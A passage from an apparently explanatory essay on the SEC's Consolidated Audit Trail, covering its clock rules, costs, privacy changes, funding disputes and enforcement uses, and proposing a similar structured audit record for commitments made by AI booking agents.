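In the table, broker B seems to receive the order five milliseconds before broker A sends it. This can happen because brokers' clocks need only be within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two of them can differ by up to 100 milliseconds. If all of a day's events fell within the six and a half hours of regular trading, about 2.6 million would occur every 100 milliseconds. The identifiers can put different firms' reports in order, which timestamps alone can't do when clocks differ this much. Legis1's *SEC Proposes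 Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists the clock rules in the SEC's latest proposal. The rules also allow clocks used only for manual orders to be off by a second, and require firms to keep their synchronisation logs for three years.

Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade. They learn of errors by noon and have until 8 a.m. on the third day to correct them. Regulators get the corrected, linked data by 8 a.m. on the sixth day, which is soon enough for an investigation but too late to stop an order in progress.

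Because sender and receiver both report, the software can detect when one of them has omitted a report. If broker B reports receiving R5 and broker A never reported sending it, the chain has a gap. To find such a gap in the Vienna booking, an auditor would have to collect two companies' logs. Trading firms have asked the SEC to stop requiring duplicate reports of orders they send to exchanges, which is reasonable where the exchange has no motive to hide an order.

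The chain of records can still break when a broker combines several customers' orders into one larger order, using separate systems that have no direct link between them. The SEC has excused firms from linking such orders until January 2028. An agent that merged ten travellers' requests into one block booking would cause the same problem unless it recorded which requests it had merged.

### What it costs to run

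In 2016 the SEC estimated that CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to operate. The first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. Most of the overrun seems to come from volume, since the system handles more than ten times as many events as its designers planned for. CAT LLC (2026) reports technology costs for 2023 and 2024, which make it possible to work out a cost per event:

| Year | Events | Cost | Cost per billion events |
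|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 estimate | 14.6 trillion | $55.8 million | $3,818 |
| 2023, technology only | 116 trillion | $174.9 million | $1,508 |
| 2024, technology only | 154 trillion | $184.5 million | $1,198 |
| 2026 budget, if volume stays at the 2024 level | 154 trillion | $156 million | $1,013 |

The cost per event in 2024 was less than a third of the estimate, but the planners underestimated how much traffic automated trading would generate. On a typical day, options exchanges published 8.8 billion quotes in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025. A forecast made today of how many messages agents will send could easily be wrong by as much.

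CAT LLC's budgets combine storage, processing and linking under "cloud hosting", which its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) puts at $21.4 million for the first quarter and $18.7 million for each later one, or about $78 million for the year. Storage is probably the smaller part. If an event takes up 200 bytes, which is a guess, a year's events fill 31 petabytes. At the cloud price used earlier for agents' text, one copy would cost $7.4 million a year, a tenth of the hosting bill. Keeping three years of events would raise that share to less than a third. Most of the rest presumably pays for checking, linking, searching and extra copies, so a formula based only on storage greatly understates the cost of a working system.

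The same figures suggest that the number of messages would not rule out such a system for agents. If the 10^15 tokens a month in the earlier estimate came in messages of 500 tokens, there would be 24 trillion messages a year, far fewer than CAT handles. Processing them at CAT's 2024 rate would cost $2.4 million a month, compared with $1.44 million for storing the text, though that rate applies to short reports with fixed fields.

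It also leaves out what the firms spend preparing their reports. In 2016 the SEC put the whole industry's cost at about $1.7 billion a year, some thirty times its estimate for the central database. The extra cost was much smaller because brokers were already spending a similar amount on older reporting systems that the new one would replace, but companies that run agents have no such systems.

### Which cuts saved money

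CAT LLC reduced its 2025 budget to about $228 million in May and $188 million in November, then approved about $156 million for 2026. The SEC had allowed several changes:

| SEC decision | What it allowed |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Less processing of options market makers' quotes, and cheaper storage for raw data after 15 days |
| September 2025 | Later deadlines for linking, less reprocessing of late reports, and looser rules on searching and storage |
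| March 2026 | Deletion of all data after three years and of market makers' options quotes after six months, with a cap on spending |

In May 2025, CAT LLC's *2025 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) projected $81.0 million for cloud hosting in the second and third quarters. The December version (2025) lists $52.6 million for the same six months, 35 percent less. The SEC's September decision came on the last day of that period, so it can't explain the drop. The savings must have come from the earlier decision and from improvements made by CAT LLC and its contractor.

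Market makers' quotes were an obvious place to cut costs, because computers update them constantly and most never lead to a trade. Operators of agents could likewise keep accepted offers for years and delete status messages such as "working" after a few weeks. They would first have to identify the unimportant messages, which is easy when each message has a field for the type of event and much harder when it is free text.

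### Taking out the names

The original plan would have put investors' social security numbers, names, addresses and dates of birth in the database. In March 2020 the SEC dropped social security numbers, account numbers and dates of birth. In February 2025 it excused firms from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and let CAT LLC delete the personal data it already held.

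Regulators can still recognise the same customer at different brokers. Each broker converts the customer's social security number into a code and sends only the code to an isolated part of the system, which converts it again into an identifier that is the same at every broker. Two steps are safer than one because a plain hash of a nine-digit number or a passport number is easy to reverse by guessing. The method works less well for foreigners, who may get several identifiers because they give one broker a passport number and another a different document. The owner of several AI agents could deliberately get several identifiers in the same way.

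To learn who is behind an identifier, an investigator has to ask the broker, which normally has ten business days to answer. The New York Stock Exchange has told the SEC that it needs the identifiers to supervise trading properly.

Removing names does not make the data anonymous. Directors of US companies must publish their trades in their own company's shares. Someone who stole the database could match a few of those trades to an identifier and then see everything else the director had bought or sold.

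Hester Peirce, who became an SEC commissioner in 2018, objects to the collection itself as mass surveillance of people's financial lives, since it covers millions of investors whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing. The American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, argues that collecting personal data violated the Fourth Amendment. A separate class action in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to order the database at all.

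The Supreme Court's 1974 decision on bank records relied partly on the fact that the government needed legal process to see the records. SEC staff can search CAT without asking a court or the broker, so the decision supports the SEC less than it might seem to. In its April release, the SEC asked how to stop an official from using the database to monitor someone out of personal or political animosity.

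### Who decides and who pays

Each exchange has one vote on CAT LLC's operating committee, even if several belong to the same company. FINRA complains that four groups of exchanges control 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers have no votes, although they pay much of the cost.

In 2023 the SEC approved a plan to fund the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) with a fee on each trade, split equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. According to CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023), brokers would pay most of the cost. A federal appeals court threw out the plan in July 2025. According to the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), the court objected to two omissions, not to the three-way split itself. The court found that the SEC had not explained why exchanges could pass their third on to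 brokers, who might then have paid everything, and that it had left CAT's actual costs out of its economic analysis.

In March 2026, the SEC approved a similar split but barred exchanges from charging their share directly to brokers. Brokers' fees end on 31 March 2028 unless the SEC acts again. Opponents, including the American Securities Association, went back to the same court within days of the order.

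On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed ending this arrangement. Under the proposal, the SEC would own and run the database, brokers and exchanges would report to it directly, and Congress would pay. SIFMA (2026) had made this its main recommendation, and Nasdaq, Citadel and FINRA also supported congressional funding. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost*, reports that the plan aims to cut annual costs by more than $100 million. Most of that saving has already happened if it is measured against the first 2025 budget. A cut of that size from the 2026 budget would leave about $56 million, which is almost exactly the original estimate, for at least ten times the planned volume.

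The change would make the agency that decides what to collect accountable to Congress for the cost. It would also give the data to an agency that, as Randall notes, recently had a data lapse of its own. The association's president, Chris Iacovella, welcomed the proposal but called CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", and government ownership would not make it less attractive to thieves.

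### What regulators get for the money

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025, defended the database by saying that regulators had previously "lacked a consolidated view" of orders from start to finish. The database's clearest benefit is in detecting spoofing, in which a trader places large sell orders to push a price down, buys cheaply, and cancels the sell orders. The blue sheets show only the purchase, while CAT also shows the cancelled orders and uses the customer identifier to connect them to the purchase, even if the trader used two brokers.

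After shares in the retailer GameStop soared in January 2021, SEC staff used CAT to see who had traded them. The number of accounts trading the stock in a day rose from about 10,000 at the start of the month to nearly 900,000 on 27 January. Without the database, the staff would have had to ask many brokers and combine their answers.

In December 2022 the SEC charged Lawrence Billimek, a trader at an asset manager, and Alan Williams. Billimek allegedly tipped Williams about the firm's upcoming orders. The SEC used CAT to uncover the scheme, which it says made at least $47 million. The tips were not in the database, but investigators could see that Williams kept trading just before the firm did, which gave them a reason to look for the tips elsewhere.

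These examples show that CAT is useful, but it is less clear whether it is worth $156 million a year. Nobody seems to have published a count of cases that would have failed without it, and the SEC asked the public in its April release whether the database is necessary.

### Where trading looks like conversation

An order to buy 1,000 shares at $20 means the same thing to everyone who handles it, but an agent can send a request such as "Something quiet, and my client can't manage stairs," which doesn't fit into standard fields like price and quantity. Stock orders also come from a few thousand registered firms that the SEC or FINRA can fine or expel, whereas anyone can start an agent without registering it.

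CAT's own exceptions show how quickly the method runs into trouble when trading becomes less standardised. The SEC has dealt with several such cases:

| What happens | What the SEC decided | Equivalent in the Vienna booking |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers and market makers call out orders and prices on an exchange floor | No reports until the end of July 2030 | A phone call to the hotel |
| A dealer answers an electronic request for a price but must still confirm before any trade | No reports, with no end date | "We could probably do €280" |
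| A firm sets an instruction on its connection to an exchange instead of in each order | Only the receiver reports it | A standing agreement that all bookings from one travel agency need step-free rooms |

The second exception matters most for agents. The SEC decided that collecting such replies was not worth the difficulty and cost, since regulators would still see any order that followed. That may be right for stocks, but in the Vienna booking the agents discuss the steps in tentative replies, and two hotels could fix their prices in messages that never become a firm offer.

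Firms objected to reporting what was said on the trading floor, partly because each participant might have to hire someone just to do this. The SEC replied that floor traders already enter much of the information in handheld devices, and has since asked whether AI could capture the rest. A language model could now turn much free text into fixed fields, but it would sometimes misread a tentative remark as a promise. It would be safer for the two agents to fill in the fields themselves when they make a commitment, because each could then reject an entry it disagreed with.

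### A fixed format for agents' commitments

A record of this kind would leave out the conversation and cover only steps that bind someone or move money. AP2's signed mandates already do this for payments. Borrowing CAT's two-sided reports and linked identifiers would extend the record to the agreement that comes before payment:

| Event | Who reports it | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Firm offer | Both agents | Price, dates, room type, conditions |
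| Acceptance | Both agents | Identifier of the offer, each condition confirmed or refused |
| Payment | Hotel's agent and payment agent | Amount, identifier of the acceptance |
| Change or cancellation | Both agents | What changed and who authorised it |

If the offer listed step-free access as a requirement and the hotel's acceptance did not confirm it, the traveller's agent could refuse to pay. The record would then prevent a dispute as well as help to settle one. Recording a billion such events a day would cost about $440,000 a year at CAT's 2024 rate. The real figure would be higher, because a smaller system still needs software, security and staff.

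The fields would cover only conditions somebody had thought of in advance. Hotels could agree on a list that included step-free access and perhaps nut allergies, but a box for "other requests" would bring back free text. Health details would need the same protection in a form as in a conversation.

Investigating a complaint would not require a central database, because each company could keep its own reports and produce them when asked, and an auditor could link them through the identifiers. The SEC needs a central database because it also looks for patterns before anyone has complained. Detecting price-fixing by hotels requires the same kind of search, which a shared record of accepted prices would make possible, but proof of an agreement would still have to come from the agents' messages.
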